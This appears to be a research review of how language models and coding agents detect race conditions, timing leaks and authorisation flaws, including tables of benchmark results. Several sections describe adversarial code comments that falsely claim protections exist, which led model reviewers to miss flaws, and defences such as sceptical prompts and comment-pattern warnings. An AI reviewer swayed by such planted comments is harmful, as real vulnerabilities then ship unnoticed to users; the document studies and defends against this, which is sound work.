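Three threads of ten steps each can run in about 5.6 trillion orders, which is too many to test, but a reviewer doesn't need to check them all. In the file example, a program of ten steps has 11 points at which the user could replace the file, and only the one between the check and the opening is dangerous. The reviewer has to realise that something outside the visible code could happen at that point.

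### A comparison that takes too long

A timing leak can occur in a program with only one thread. Suppose a program compares a four-digit code with the secret 7391 and stops at the first wrong digit. It rejects 2000 after one comparison and 7000 after two, so the second rejection takes slightly longer. An attacker who can measure the difference can work out the code one digit at a time, in at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000. In practice, other delays obscure this difference, so the attacker has to repeat each measurement many times.

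The flaw, CWE-208, is easy to overlook because the comparison always gives the correct result. The source code may contain only `supplied == secret`, while the code that stops at the first difference is in the language's library. Programmers avoid the leak by using a function designed to take the same time wherever the first difference is, such as Python's `hmac.compare_digest`. A reviewer who knows this can find many timing leaks without measuring anything, by looking for secrets compared without such a function.

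### Thornton's two programs

Thornton's list of persistently missed flaws includes one check-then-use race and one timing flaw, each in a Python program. Without any comments in the code, three of the five commercial models missed the race and four missed the timing flaw. One example of each can't establish a general rule, because the models may have had trouble with something particular to that program, and Thornton ran each test only once. The counts are also doubtful because both programs are among the first 30, where his figures contradict each other.

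Thornton has better evidence when he compares ordinary misses with the effect of comments. The five commercial models together had roughly 34 misses on the bare code, while adversarial comments caused a net loss of only one detection. But the 34 misses cover every type of flaw in the benchmark, and even if the results are taken at face value, the race condition and the timing flaw account for only seven of them.

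Two of the five models found the race and one found the timing flaw, so his results don't support his claim that reasoning about time and about combinations of parts is a boundary "that current architectures cannot cross". He also says that static analysers can detect both flaws, so finding them may not require that kind of reasoning.

### A hundred programs with and without races

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) provides a much better test of races. It uses C programs from a 2025 competition for verification tools, which try to prove mathematically that a program has or lacks a certain kind of error. The tools' results supplied the correct answers. Of the 500 tasks, 100 concerned data races, half of them in programs that had one.

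A data race is narrower than a race condition. It occurs when two threads access the same memory at the same time, at least one of them changes it, and nothing keeps the accesses from interfering with each other. For example, two threads might each add 1 to a counter that stands at 5. If both read the 5 before either writes its result, the counter ends at 6 instead of 7. In the file example, a file changes rather than the program's memory, so it isn't a data race.

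Fourteen models read each program without running it, four times each, with reasoning modes turned off. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Racy programs caught | Race-free programs cleared | Memory-safety errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5% | 92.0% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.5% | 98.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0% | 97.0% | 83.5% |
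| GPT-OSS 120B | 89.5% | 99.0% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 74.0% | 94.0% | 73.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54.5% | 96.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 37.0% | 97.0% | 27.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 caught nearly every race and raised almost no false alarms, so it can't have scored well just by flagging everything. Qwen3-Coder-30B also raised few false alarms, but mainly because it declared most programs safe, including 63% of those with races.

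On average, the 14 models detected 71% of data races, compared with 67% of arithmetic overflows and 62% of memory-safety errors. Only failures to terminate had a higher detection rate, at 79%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models have particular trouble with the order of events.

It may still overstate how well the models would do in an ordinary review. The prompt defined a data race and asked whether the program had one, whereas Thornton's prompt asked for any security flaw. A model that can detect a race when asked about one may not report it when asked for any flaw. The programs were also single files of at most 400 lines, and the models only had to report whether there was a race, not where it was. Bayer and colleagues did not check whether the models had seen the programs in training.

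Explicitly asking a language model to look for concurrency can also produce false alarms. *Identifying Concurrency Bug Reports via Linguistic Patterns* (2026) found this tendency in tests on written bug reports. On code, Bayer and colleagues found the same error mostly in weaker models, such as Qwen3-8B, which did not identify 17% of the race-free programs as race-free.

The benchmark doesn't cover timing leaks, so the claim that models are bad at finding them still rests on Thornton's one program.

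### When all the code is there

A detector can miss a race because it reasons badly about the code, because it doesn't have all the relevant code, or because nobody can confirm the race without running the program. Bayer and colleagues' test comes close to isolating the first cause, because each program fitted in a single file and the model had all of it except the standard libraries.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to classify 205 answers that had missed a race condition. About 52% overlooked the sequence of events that caused it, typically because the model traced only the program's normal course. Another 13% contained a reasoning mistake. In the remaining 35%, the model identified the problem but dismissed it, often on the grounds that it wouldn't matter when the program ran. These shares are approximate because the classifier was also one of the tested models, although the researchers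 reviewed some answers by hand.

Longer programs were harder for weaker models to reason about. Qwen3-32B caught 49.5% of races overall but only 15.6% of those in programs longer than 100 lines. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 93.8% of the races in the longer programs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all of them. Judging by the percentages, only eight of the longer programs had races, which is enough to show a large difference between models but too few to rank the best ones.

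Training can improve this kind of reasoning. Bayer and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 3,208 records of how a program's steps lead to an error, produced by an analysis tool that works through code using symbols in place of specific inputs. With its reasoning mode on, the model detected 69% of races after training, up from 45%, and correctly identified about as many race-free programs as before. The tool doesn't look for races, so the model seems to have learned something more general about following a program's behaviour. The test included only 50 programs with races, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

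### When the race spans many functions

In a large program, the two pieces of code that cause a race may be thousands of lines apart. One file can contain the thread that uses an object and another the thread that destroys it, and each file looks correct on its own. *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (2026) argues that existing agents do badly at repairing concurrency bugs because the bugs are spread across a program and the agents probably overlook constraints on the order of events. The difficulty it describes is real, but its comparison used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is weak evidence about current agents.

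A discovery in the Linux kernel shows that a model can find such a race by reading if it gets the right code. In May 2025, Heelan described testing OpenAI's o3 on ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He gave the model about 12,000 lines of code and asked it to find memory that the program uses after releasing it. The model had no tools, so it couldn't run the code.

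Its answers included a flaw that Heelan hadn't known about. The file-sharing protocol lets two connections use the same login session. If one connection logs off, its thread frees the object in memory that describes the user, while a thread serving the other connection may still be using it. The official record, OSV's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025), confirms that the flaw depends on another thread using the same object.

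People often attach a success rate of 8 in 100 or 1 in 100 to this discovery, but both figures belong to a different flaw. Heelan had already found that one himself, in the code that handles Kerberos logins, and used it as a test:

| Model and code | Runs that found the Kerberos flaw |
|---|---|
| o3, about 3,300 lines | 8 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, about 3,300 lines | 3 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, about 3,300 lines | 0 of 100 |
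| o3, about 12,000 lines | 1 of 100 |

The new race turned up during the 100 runs on 12,000 lines of code. Heelan doesn't say how many of those runs reported it, so its detection rate is unknown. He puts the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50.

Extra context isn't a complete solution. In the Kerberos results, o3 found the known flaw less often in the longer input, which contained the code for all the server's commands. Including everything may make a flaw harder for the model to pick out, although leaving code out may hide one half of a race from it.

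Human experts have the same trouble. Heelan had proposed fixing the Kerberos flaw by releasing the user's memory and then immediately clearing the reference to it. When he read o3's report on the logoff race, he realised that another thread could still use the memory in the short gap between the two steps. He then checked o3's earlier reports on the Kerberos flaw and found that only some of them contained the same mistake.

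### What running the program adds

Heelan's discovery shows that a detector can sometimes find a race without running the program. Running it is more useful for confirming a suspected race, but the harmful ordering may almost never occur. *Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) gives a small example in which two threads add items to a shared list and one occasionally overwrites the other's item. On an eight-core computer, the error often took more than a thousand runs to appear.

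If an error appears once in a thousand runs on average, a thousand runs have about a 63% chance of revealing it, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%. So a developer who tries to reproduce a reported race a few times and sees no error has learned very little. Tools that locate bugs by running tests have a related problem, according to *ConFL* (2026), because a concurrency test may pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code, and reliable tests for these bugs are rare.

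*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) measured how much harder race conditions are to trigger than other flaws. Its agents were given the patches for 100 known Linux kernel flaws and had to write programs that triggered each flaw in the unpatched kernel. They could read the source code, run the kernel in a virtual machine and inspect it with a debugger.

| Type of flaw | Medium effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
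| Races | 5 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
| Other flaws | 42 of 76 | 49 of 76 |

Part of this gap comes from the kind of memory error involved. Nearly all the races caused the kernel to use or release memory that it had already released, and such errors were harder for the agents to trigger even without a race. Among errors of this kind, the success rates were 18% for races and 48% for the rest at medium effort, and 27% and 60% at extra-high effort, so a race still made the task much harder. But these agents already had the fix, which showed them roughly where the flaw was, so their failures measure how hard a race is to trigger, not how often a detector would miss it.

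Dynamic race detectors are conventional tools that watch a program's memory accesses as it runs, and they make finding a race depend less on lucky timing. *DR.FIX* (2025), a system for repairing data races, cites two well-known ones, Eraser and ThreadSanitizer. Eraser checks whether threads consistently hold the same lock when they use a shared variable. ThreadSanitizer looks for conflicting accesses that nothing in the program forces into a particular order. Either tool can report a race even if the threads' accesses didn't collide in that run and no harm resulted.

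These detectors can only analyze what the program does while they are running. If no test makes one thread log off while another is using the same session, the conflicting accesses never happen and the detector can't report them. A language model can consider that case without a test, but it may also report a conflict that the program prevents. Detectors that monitor memory also miss the file race described earlier, because the conflict is over a file, and they aren't designed to find timing leaks. None of the studies described here ran a dynamic race detector and a language model on the same programs, so the two methods' miss rates can't be compared directly.

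The two approaches can work together, as a race in the Linux kernel's bonding driver shows. The driver makes several network connections act as one. To broadcast a packet, it sends a copy over every connection except the last, which gets the original. But another thread can add a connection during the broadcast. The driver may then treat two connections in turn as the last and use the original packet again after freeing its memory.

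*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports that this flaw, CVE-2026-31419, survived from January 2022 to March 2026. During that time, developers reviewed the code repeatedly and Google's automated tester, or fuzzer, ran continuously on the kernel. The kernel's testing tools also include a dynamic race detector, KCSAN. Fuzzers try large numbers of inputs and concentrate on those that reach new code. This race needed two pieces of already reached code to run at almost the same moment, so the fuzzer had no sign of progress until the race happened.

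Bajaj and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code that sends packets and the code that changes the settings, and identify related functions in the two. They then focused the fuzzer on those functions, and it eventually triggered a crash. The crash report didn't make the cause obvious, so the agent suggested a race and wrote a program to test for it. After many failures, the test succeeded within several hours, which confirmed that the flaw was real.

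Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, exploited "subtle race conditions" in Linux and other operating systems to gain higher privileges. Like the bonding flaw and Heelan's discovery, this shows that models can find races in serious software. None of the three accounts gives a miss rate for races, because nobody knows how many other races the models missed.

Moine and colleagues offer a way to confirm a race without waiting for it to happen. The model writes a proof that a particular ordering of steps leads to the error, and a separate program checks the proof. In their tests, an agent wrote valid proofs for planted bugs at an average of less than a dollar each. It also found and proved two previously unknown bugs in a library for OCaml, the programming language that the method covers. A valid proof rules out a false alarm however rarely the error occurs, at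 least under the method's simplified account of how memory works. The method doesn't help with races that the model fails to identify as possible bugs.

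## Why are authorisation flaws hard to find?

Authorisation flaws are hard to find because they are often missing checks, and the code alone may not show whether the program needs one. In tests from 2026, AI agents that searched whole web applications on their own missed most of the known flaws. But agents flagged more than 90% of flawed functions when researchers told them which function to examine, so a large part of the difficulty is knowing where to look.

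### An invoice anyone can read

Authentication establishes who a user is, usually through a login. Authorisation determines what that user may do. A web application can get authentication right and authorisation wrong, as in this Python code, which returns an invoice by its number:

```
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def get_invoice(invoice_id):
    return Invoice.query.get(invoice_id)
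```

The second line rejects anyone who hasn't logged in. Suppose Alice logs in and opens her own invoice, number 500. She then changes the number in the address to 501, which is Ben's invoice. The program confirms that she has logged in, fetches invoice 501 and sends it to her. It never checks whether the invoice belongs to her.

Security researchers call this an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR (CWE-639). It is a form of broken access control, which has topped the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of web security risks, since 2021. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case of broken access control at OpenReview, the site where many machine-learning conferences run peer review. In November 2025, a flaw there exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions, and some reviewers then received threats and bribe offers.

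A database query open to SQL injection is a flaw in any application, but whether the invoice code is flawed depends on the application. As Duarte and colleagues point out, the same code would be correct if invoices were shared documents. It would also be safe if another part of the program had already blocked Alice's request. To be sure the code is flawed, a reviewer has to know who may read invoices and confirm that no other part of the program checks access.

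A program can also have a check that tests the wrong thing. In an example from Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), the web address contains an organisation's number and an invoice's number, and the program confirms that the invoice belongs to the organisation. But the user supplies both numbers, so Alice can see Ben's invoice by entering its number and his organisation's. The program also needs to confirm that Alice belongs to the organisation.

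Checks on the wrong object are about as common as missing checks in the largest recent collection of authorisation flaws. In *Suspected Until Inspected*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) report 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 popular open-source applications, and they confirmed each flaw with a working exploit. The application had no check in 40 cases and checked the wrong object in 41. In most of the rest, it either let users specify whose permissions to check or carried on after a check had failed.

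One of these flaws was in a function that deletes access tokens, which let other programs log in on a user's behalf. Before deleting a token, the function checked whether the user was allowed to, but it assumed the token belonged to that user instead of looking up the real owner, so the check always passed. Anyone with an account who learned the identifier of another person's token could delete it.

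### Rules in other files, or nowhere

Web frameworks let programmers put an authorisation check far from the code it protects. The check may be in a function that fetches the record, in a parent class, or in a configuration file that lists the application's URLs. Semgrep gives an example of a function that seems to return any project to anyone, but it calls a function in a different file that refuses everyone except the project's owner. A detector that reads only the first file will raise a false alarm.

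Sometimes nobody has written the rule down, and a reviewer has to infer it from similar code. In a plugin for Mattermost, a workplace chat program, Yang and colleagues found that users had to own a comment to edit or delete it, but not to restore a deleted one. The code for restoring comments looked wrong only when compared with the code for editing and deleting them. Mattermost has since confirmed the flaw.

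Annotations can create a gap even when each one is valid. An annotation is a label, like `@login_required` above, that tells the framework to apply some behaviour to a piece of code. In Spring, a Java framework, an access annotation on a class covers all its methods, but a method's own annotation replaces it. Suppose a class admits only administrators, and a programmer labels one of its methods as requiring a login, expecting both rules to apply. Spring applies only the method's rule, so any logged-in user can call that method. To notice the gap, a reviewer has to know that the method's annotation replaces the class's.

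### Thornton's Java programs

Thornton has little evidence for his claim that complex authorisation logic is a greater threat than deceptive comments. The five commercial models detected 75% of the access-control flaws in Java code without comments, but that figure comes from only four programs, or about 20 answers. In JavaScript, the models detected 95% of access-control flaws, also in four programs, compared with 89% of injection flaws. The benchmark has no Python programs with access-control flaws.

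His best example is sample 020, a Java program that three of the five models missed on bare code. He says its annotations are individually correct but unsafe in combination. However, his records for the first 30 programs, including this one, contradict each other, and he ran each test only once.

Three commercial models missed the authorisation flaw in Sample 089 only when the adversarial comments were present. For every other program in that test, the comments caused at most one model to miss the flaw. Thornton lists Sample 089 among the flaws that evade detection "regardless of comments, prompts, or defenses", but his own result contradicts this.

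The comments may have worked because this flaw is hard to confirm from the code alone. Thornton says that the program authorises users in several steps and relies on information that isn't explicit in the code. His adversarial comments typically claim that a protection exists elsewhere, and a model given only one file can't rule that out. With an SQL injection, the unsafe query is at least visible. Misleading text may therefore matter more when the code a model is given doesn't show whether the program is safe. This fits the pull-request study by Melo and colleagues, in which agents often accepted a claim that a deleted security check was redundant.

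But sample 089 is a single program, and chance could have played a part. If each model's induced misses had fallen on programs at random, the probability of any program fooling three models would have been about 2%. The real probability is higher because models' answers vary more on difficult programs. Repeating the test on sample 089 with and without the comments would be easy and would show whether the effect is real.

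Li and colleagues found some further evidence that judgements about authorisation are unstable. In their study of obfuscation, results for access control flaws were among those that fluctuated most. This may be partly because renaming can remove hints about who is supposed to have access. But some flaws were detected only after obfuscation, while others were detected only before it, so the finding doesn't show that obfuscation generally hides authorisation flaws.

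### What coding agents report in real applications

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes a much larger test, which ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini on 11 open-source Python web applications totalling more than 800,000 lines of code. The researchers asked the agents to look for one type of flaw at a time and reviewed all 445 reports by hand. Semgrep sells a static analyser and AI-based security tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose agents need help.

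| Type of flaw | Claude Code: real | Claude Code: false alarms | Codex: real | Codex: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDOR | 13 | 46 | 0 | 5 |
| Authentication bypass | 6 | 52 | 5 | 32 |
| Path traversal | 5 | 31 | 8 | 9 |
| SQL injection | 2 | 36 | 0 | 5 |
| Server-side request forgery | 8 | 57 | 8 | 15 |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 | 62 | 0 | 28 |

Claude Code's reports of insecure direct object references (IDOR), a type of authorisation flaw, were right 22% of the time. This was its best rate for any type of flaw and four times its rate for SQL injection. This seems to contradict the idea that authorisation is especially hard for language models.

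The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the share of correct reports depends partly on how many real flaws there are to find. Popular applications may have few SQL injections left, since conventional tools already look for them. Also, ten of the 13 real IDORs that Claude Code found were in one application. In the other ten, only 3 of Claude Code's 49 IDOR reports were correct. Semgrep couldn't measure how many flaws were missed, because nobody knows how many these applications contain.

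The agents' answers also varied between runs. An agent given the same request three times for one application reported 3, 6 and 11 possible IDORs, which only partly overlapped.

Two months later, Semgrep added results for Codex with GPT-5-Codex, which found 2 real IDORs and raised 42 false alarms. That brought the total for all three agents to 15 real flaws and 93 false alarms. The researchers then grouped the reports by where the application kept its authorisation checks:

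| Where the checks were | Claude Code: correct reports | Codex with GPT-5-Codex: correct reports |
|---|---|---|
| No check at all | 11 of 16 | 0 of 5 |
| In one function or file | 3 of 6 | 1 of 25 |
| Spread across several files | 0 of 19 | 1 of 10 |
| Applied automatically by the framework | 0 of 18 | 0 of 4 |

None of Claude Code's 37 reports was right when the checks were in several files or the framework applied them automatically. Often the agent had reported a check as missing when it existed somewhere else. This pattern is clear even though Claude Code's column adds up to 14 correct reports, one more than the 13 in the main results.

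Claude Code could find a subtle mistake when all the relevant code was in one place. In Indico, a program for managing conferences, a function that returned a user's details stored the person making the request in a variable called `user`, then overwrote that variable with the person whose details it was about to return. The permission check therefore tested whether that person could edit their own account, so it always passed. Semgrep reported the flaw, now listed as CVE-2025-59034, to Indico's developers.

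These agents are now more than a year old. Eight days after Semgrep published its IDOR analysis, *Catching IDORs, Broken Authorization, and Other Logic Issues with Semgrep AI-Powered Detection* (Moxon, 2025) promoted the company's own product for finding such flaws. The product combines a language model with static analysis, and Moxon says it is more accurate than a model alone.

### Searching the application

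To measure missed flaws directly, Duarte and colleagues collected 30 authorisation flaws that developers of 25 open-source web applications had disclosed in 2025 or later, along with the code before and after each repair. The applications had a median of 220 routes, which are the addresses and request types that an application answers.

Their system, ABSENTIA, first has agents list the routes and the code behind them. It then gives each route to an agent, which works out what rules the route should enforce, finds the code that enforces them, and describes a request that would break each rule. For the invoice route above, one rule would be that only the owner may read an invoice, and a request from Alice for Ben's invoice would break it.

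To test whether this procedure mattered, the researchers also gave the same model, MiniMax-2.5, each whole application and let it search freely. In a second comparison, agents went through the routes one by one but didn't have to state any rules.

| Detector | Known flaws found | Average reports per flaw tested | Reports confirmed by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0 of 30 | not given | not given |
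| Semgrep's static analyser | 0 of 30 | 213 | not given |
| Agent searching freely | 3 of 30 | 6 | 73.6% |
| Agents going route by route | 18 of 30 | 119 | 40.5% |
| Full ABSENTIA | 19 of 30 | 77 | 50.8% |

The agent that searched freely could take 200 steps but used only 59 on average. In 24 of the 30 runs, it stopped because it considered the job finished. Searching route by route with the same model raised the number of flaws found from 3 to 18, so the agent had missed most of them because it searched incompletely, not because it couldn't recognise them.

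ABSENTIA's wider coverage produced many more reports to check. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed about half of a sample, while a human security researcher who reviewed a smaller sample confirmed 42%. Stating the rules reduced the number of reports by a third but may not have made them more accurate, since the researcher confirmed almost the same share of reports from the version without stated rules. ABSENTIA also reported two of its 19 flaws again after the developers had repaired them.

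ABSENTIA searched every route on its list and still missed 11 flaws. The list left out the routes for three of them. In the other eight cases, an agent examined the right route but didn't report the flaw. When the researchers gave the 27 listed routes to Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, it found 22 flaws instead of 19, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Two leading commercial detectors also appear to miss most IDORs, though the evidence comes from a competitor. Semgrep (2026) compared its own product with Claude Security (running Claude Mythos) and Codex Security on four code repositories, using 275 hand-checked locations, some with a real IDOR and some without. Semgrep's product found 59.9% of the real flaws, Claude Security 13.9% and Codex Security 11.3%. But 80.1% of Claude Security's reports were correct, compared with 57.5% for Semgrep's product.

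Semgrep doesn't explain how it chose the 275 places. If many came from its own product's reports, the product would have an advantage. Semgrep says people confirmed 63 flaws that Claude Security missed, and that its own product found 40 of them in all three runs. Those misses seem real, but the overall percentages need an independent test.

### Pointing an agent at the right function

Yang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that agents can recognise authorisation flaws. They took 69 functions with a known authorisation flaw and a public repair, and asked Claude Code and the Codex command-line tool about the flawed and repaired versions of each. Both agents used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and could read the rest of the repository. The researchers also tested the same model with only the function and some related code, as well as their own system, FLINT. In FLINT, the model proposes which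 checks protect the data, and a conventional program must verify each check before it counts.

| Detector | Flawed versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% |
| Codex | 97.1% | 22.9% |
| Same model with selected code only | 46.7% | 11.1% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% |

These averages give each of the 35 repositories equal weight. The agents flagged about twice as many of the flawed versions as the same model did when given selected code. Access to the whole repository probably helped, but the agents also worked through the code in several steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access.

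The agents also caught most repairs that only looked right. The researchers altered 33 of the repaired functions so that the attack worked again, for example by making the program record a failed check but carry on. Of the 31 altered functions for which every detector gave an answer, Claude Code flagged 27 and Codex 30. These results are evidence that current models can reason about authorisation.

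However, a tool can flag a vulnerable function without finding its flaw. Of another 41 functions, whose flaws nobody had previously reported, Claude Code flagged 34 and Codex flagged 40. But they identified a place within five lines of the vulnerable operation in only 21 and 23 cases, respectively. The high detection rate on the 69 known flaws may therefore be partly due to reports about something else in the same function. The model could also have seen some of those flaws in training, since their repairs were public.

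### A running application or a written policy

An authorisation flaw is usually much easier to confirm than a race condition. A tester can log in as Alice, ask for Ben's invoice and see whether it arrives. Yang and colleagues confirmed all 112 of the new flaws they found on running copies of the applications, using two ordinary accounts. But such a test needs a working installation, an account for each role and a way to bring the application into the right state. It also shows only what the application allows, so the tester still has to know that Alice shouldn't have Ben's invoice.

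None of these trials gave the detector a running application to test, so they can't show how many more flaws it would find with one. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) tests how well models repair flaws, but its materials could make such a trial easier. They include running copies of applications for 46 real flaws, each with a program that demonstrates the attack.

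A detector with a written policy could check who is supposed to have access, which should prevent many false alarms. Semgrep found that agents often reported public profiles and other intentionally shared data as flaws. Yang and colleagues checked FLINT's 24 highest-ranked reports on five whole applications and found that nine were wrong. Eight of these concerned access that the developers had intended or a permission that the application didn't require. A clear policy could have settled those eight.

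Conventional tools also seem to find more authorisation flaws when they are tailored to the software they check. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) tested static analysers on software that runs AI agents. CodeQL found 9.1% of 77 authorisation bypasses alone and 80.5% when combined with ClawAudit, which targets flaws common in this kind of software. None of the studies described here tested whether giving a language model an application's policy would help in a similar way.

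A policy wouldn't remove the difficulty altogether. Everyone would agree that users shouldn't delete one another's access tokens, but the flawed check on token deletion looked right. When Yang and colleagues showed their model the relevant code and asked for authorisation flaws, it reported none. Claude Code and Codex, using the same model, both found the flaw once the researchers pointed them to that function.

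## Which defences have been shown to help?

Telling a model to distrust comments and giving it a static analyser's findings both seemed to help in tests, but nobody has measured either fairly. The main trial (Thornton, February 2026) used only flaws that static analysers can already find, and it didn't count false alarms. Removing all the comments seems to have made detection worse in that trial. Larger systems that divide the work between a model and a static analyser find more flaws than the analyser does alone, but general-purpose agents have found even more.

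### Telling the model to distrust comments

The easiest defence to add is an extra instruction in the prompt. Thornton tested a sceptical prompt that told the model to treat comments and function descriptions as untrusted and to judge only the code that runs. Across the five commercial models, adversarial comments caused 14 induced misses with his ordinary prompt and 4 with the sceptical one. If the instruction had no effect and the misses were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, although Thornton ran each test only once.

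The instruction may have a drawback that the test couldn't show. A model that follows it ignores true comments along with false ones, and may become more likely to flag sound code, which the benchmark doesn't include.

Another prompt gave the models more instructions but did no better. It told them to list the program's inputs and its sensitive operations, then trace the data between them. With this prompt, adversarial comments induced 10 misses. Thornton thinks the fixed method made it harder for the models to notice unexpected problems, such as race conditions and logic errors.

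Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that instructions alone gave uneven and often little protection against adaptive comments. In their tests, fewer than 3% of these comments still worked when unverifiable comments were screened out beforehand, but the attackers did not adapt to the screening.

### Four defences on the same programs

Thornton used another 4,646 evaluations to test four defences on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek Chat and Sonar Pro:

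- Comment removal deletes every comment before the model reads the file. It costs almost nothing to run, but the model loses whatever the comments would have told it.
- Two reviews means that the model reads the file once with comments and once without, and the team counts any flaw found in either review. This doubles the cost and adds together the false alarms from both.
- Warnings come from a script that checks the comments against about 30 suspicious patterns and alerts the model to any matches. The script is cheap, but an attacker might avoid it by rewording a comment.
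- Static-analysis hints give the model an analyser's findings to confirm or reject. The team has to run an analyser first but pays for only one review by the model.

| Defence | Detection rate | Cases missed, of 1,160 | Earlier misses recovered, of 57 | New misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment removal | 93.2% | 79 | 17 | 39 |
| Two reviews | 96.1% | 45 | 20 | 8 |
| Warnings | 95.1% | 57 | 0 | 0 |
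| Static-analysis hints | 96.9% | 36 | 27 | 6 |

Thornton reports the detection rates and the recovered misses. The other two columns are calculated from them. All his rates are consistent with 290 cases per model, the total for two commented versions of all 100 programs and three more versions of the first 30. Across four models and four defences, that would give 4,640 evaluations, six fewer than his total. The last column also assumes that the 57 earlier misses come from these same cases, which his paper doesn't make clear.

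### The 57 baseline misses

Thornton describes the 57 misses as flaws the four models missed when given adversarial comments and the ordinary prompt. But his main results table implies only 27 such misses: 6 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8 for GPT-5.2, 7 for DeepSeek Chat and 6 for Sonar Pro. The figure of 57 makes more sense if it covers all 1,160 cases, including those with misleading and elaborate comments.

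In that case, the models detected 95.1% of the flaws before any defence, the same rate as with warnings. Warnings appear to raise detection only because Thornton compares that rate with 92.5%, his figure for adversarial comments alone. The defence trials used an easier mix of cases, more than half of which came from the first 30 programs, on which the models did unusually well.

On equal cases, then, the models missed the same 57 flaws with the warnings as without them. This is suspiciously exact, because a model's answers usually vary a little between runs. In the trial of two reviews, for example, one review included the comments, so it should have caught everything the model caught before, yet there seem to have been eight new misses. Thornton may have taken the 57 misses from the warnings trial, in which case the warnings could not have recovered any of them. Only his raw data could confirm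 this.

Thornton argues that deception caused none of the 57 misses, so warnings about deception couldn't recover any. But his main results include ten induced misses for these four models. If the comments caused them, effective warnings should have recovered some, and if they were due to chance, running the model again should have. Thornton still ranks warnings above two reviews in his recommendations, although two reviews recovered 20 misses.

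### What comment removal takes away

Of the four defences, only comment removal appears to have lost more detections than it gained. Compared with the warnings trial, which had the same overall result as no defence, it lost 11 detections for DeepSeek Chat, 8 for Sonar Pro, 3 for GPT-5.2 and none for Claude Opus 4.6.

These losses may come from very few programs, because removing the comments makes all versions of a program identical. Each model's 290 cases therefore contained only 100 different files, and a flaw that a model regularly misses could count up to five times.

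Thornton says that removing comments deprives weaker models of helpful context. This is odd, because the comments he removed in this trial were false. They may have helped by naming the flaw they denied, which could have drawn the model's attention to it. His scoring may also have given a model credit for repeating the flaw's name. Either way, the trial provides little evidence about the value of honest comments.

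Rahman and Sakib (2026), in *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges*, tested the effect of the programmers' original comments. They wrote one secure and four flawed versions of a bridge, a program that lets users move assets between blockchains. Five open-weight models, one of them in two configurations, reviewed each version 100 times with its comments and 100 times without. The models correctly diagnosed the flaw in 60% of reviews with comments and 24% of reviews without. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 188 of 400 reviews with comments and 1 of 400 without.

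However, for two of the four flaws, a comment at the vulnerable function described the missing check, and the models then identified one of these flaws in at least 99 of every 100 reviews. No comment described the missing authorisation check, and the models diagnosed that flaw correctly slightly less often with comments (20 of 600) than without (30 of 600). Programmers seldom describe a flaw they have just introduced, so ordinary comments probably help much less. The study also covered only four flaws in one program, which is a narrow sample even with each review repeated 100 times.

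Comments also help models fix bugs, even when the models had no comments in their training data, according to *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026). Fixing a known bug differs from finding a flaw, but both are easier with information about what the code is supposed to do.

Removing only the comments that the code can't confirm should lose less information, but it would still delete some honest and important ones. For example, a comment might correctly say that callers must lock some data before calling a function that changes it. The function's own code may not show this rule, and a detector may need it to find a caller that doesn't lock the data.

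### Are static-analysis hints the best defence?

Thornton says the hints were clearly the best defence, but his benchmark strongly favoured them. Conventional tools alone can find every flaw in it, whereas the models with hints missed 36 of 1,160 cases.

If each flaw had a correct hint, the models failed to report those 36 even after being told the type of flaw and the line. Thornton also says that the flaws missed most persistently, including the race condition and the timing flaw, went undetected under every defence, which would mean that models rejected or ignored correct hints about them. A team that uses hints should therefore keep the analyser's original findings and not let the model delete them unchecked.

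The keyword scoring may have hidden further failures, since a model could get credit for naming a flaw while dismissing the hint.

The trial also left out the cases where hints would do harm, since it had no sound code for the analyser to flag wrongly and no flaws that the analyser missed. In ordinary use, a model would have to reject many false alarms, and it may do that badly. In *With a Little Help from My LLM Friends* (2025), some models that sorted Semgrep's findings on Java applications made the results less accurate than Semgrep's alone, although each newer model did better.

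Wrong hints could also do harm, as Liu and Gao's false tool notes did. Hints might also lead a model to pay less attention to code that the analyser didn't flag. Nobody has tested this, but OpenAI kept such findings out of Codex Security because of a similar concern.

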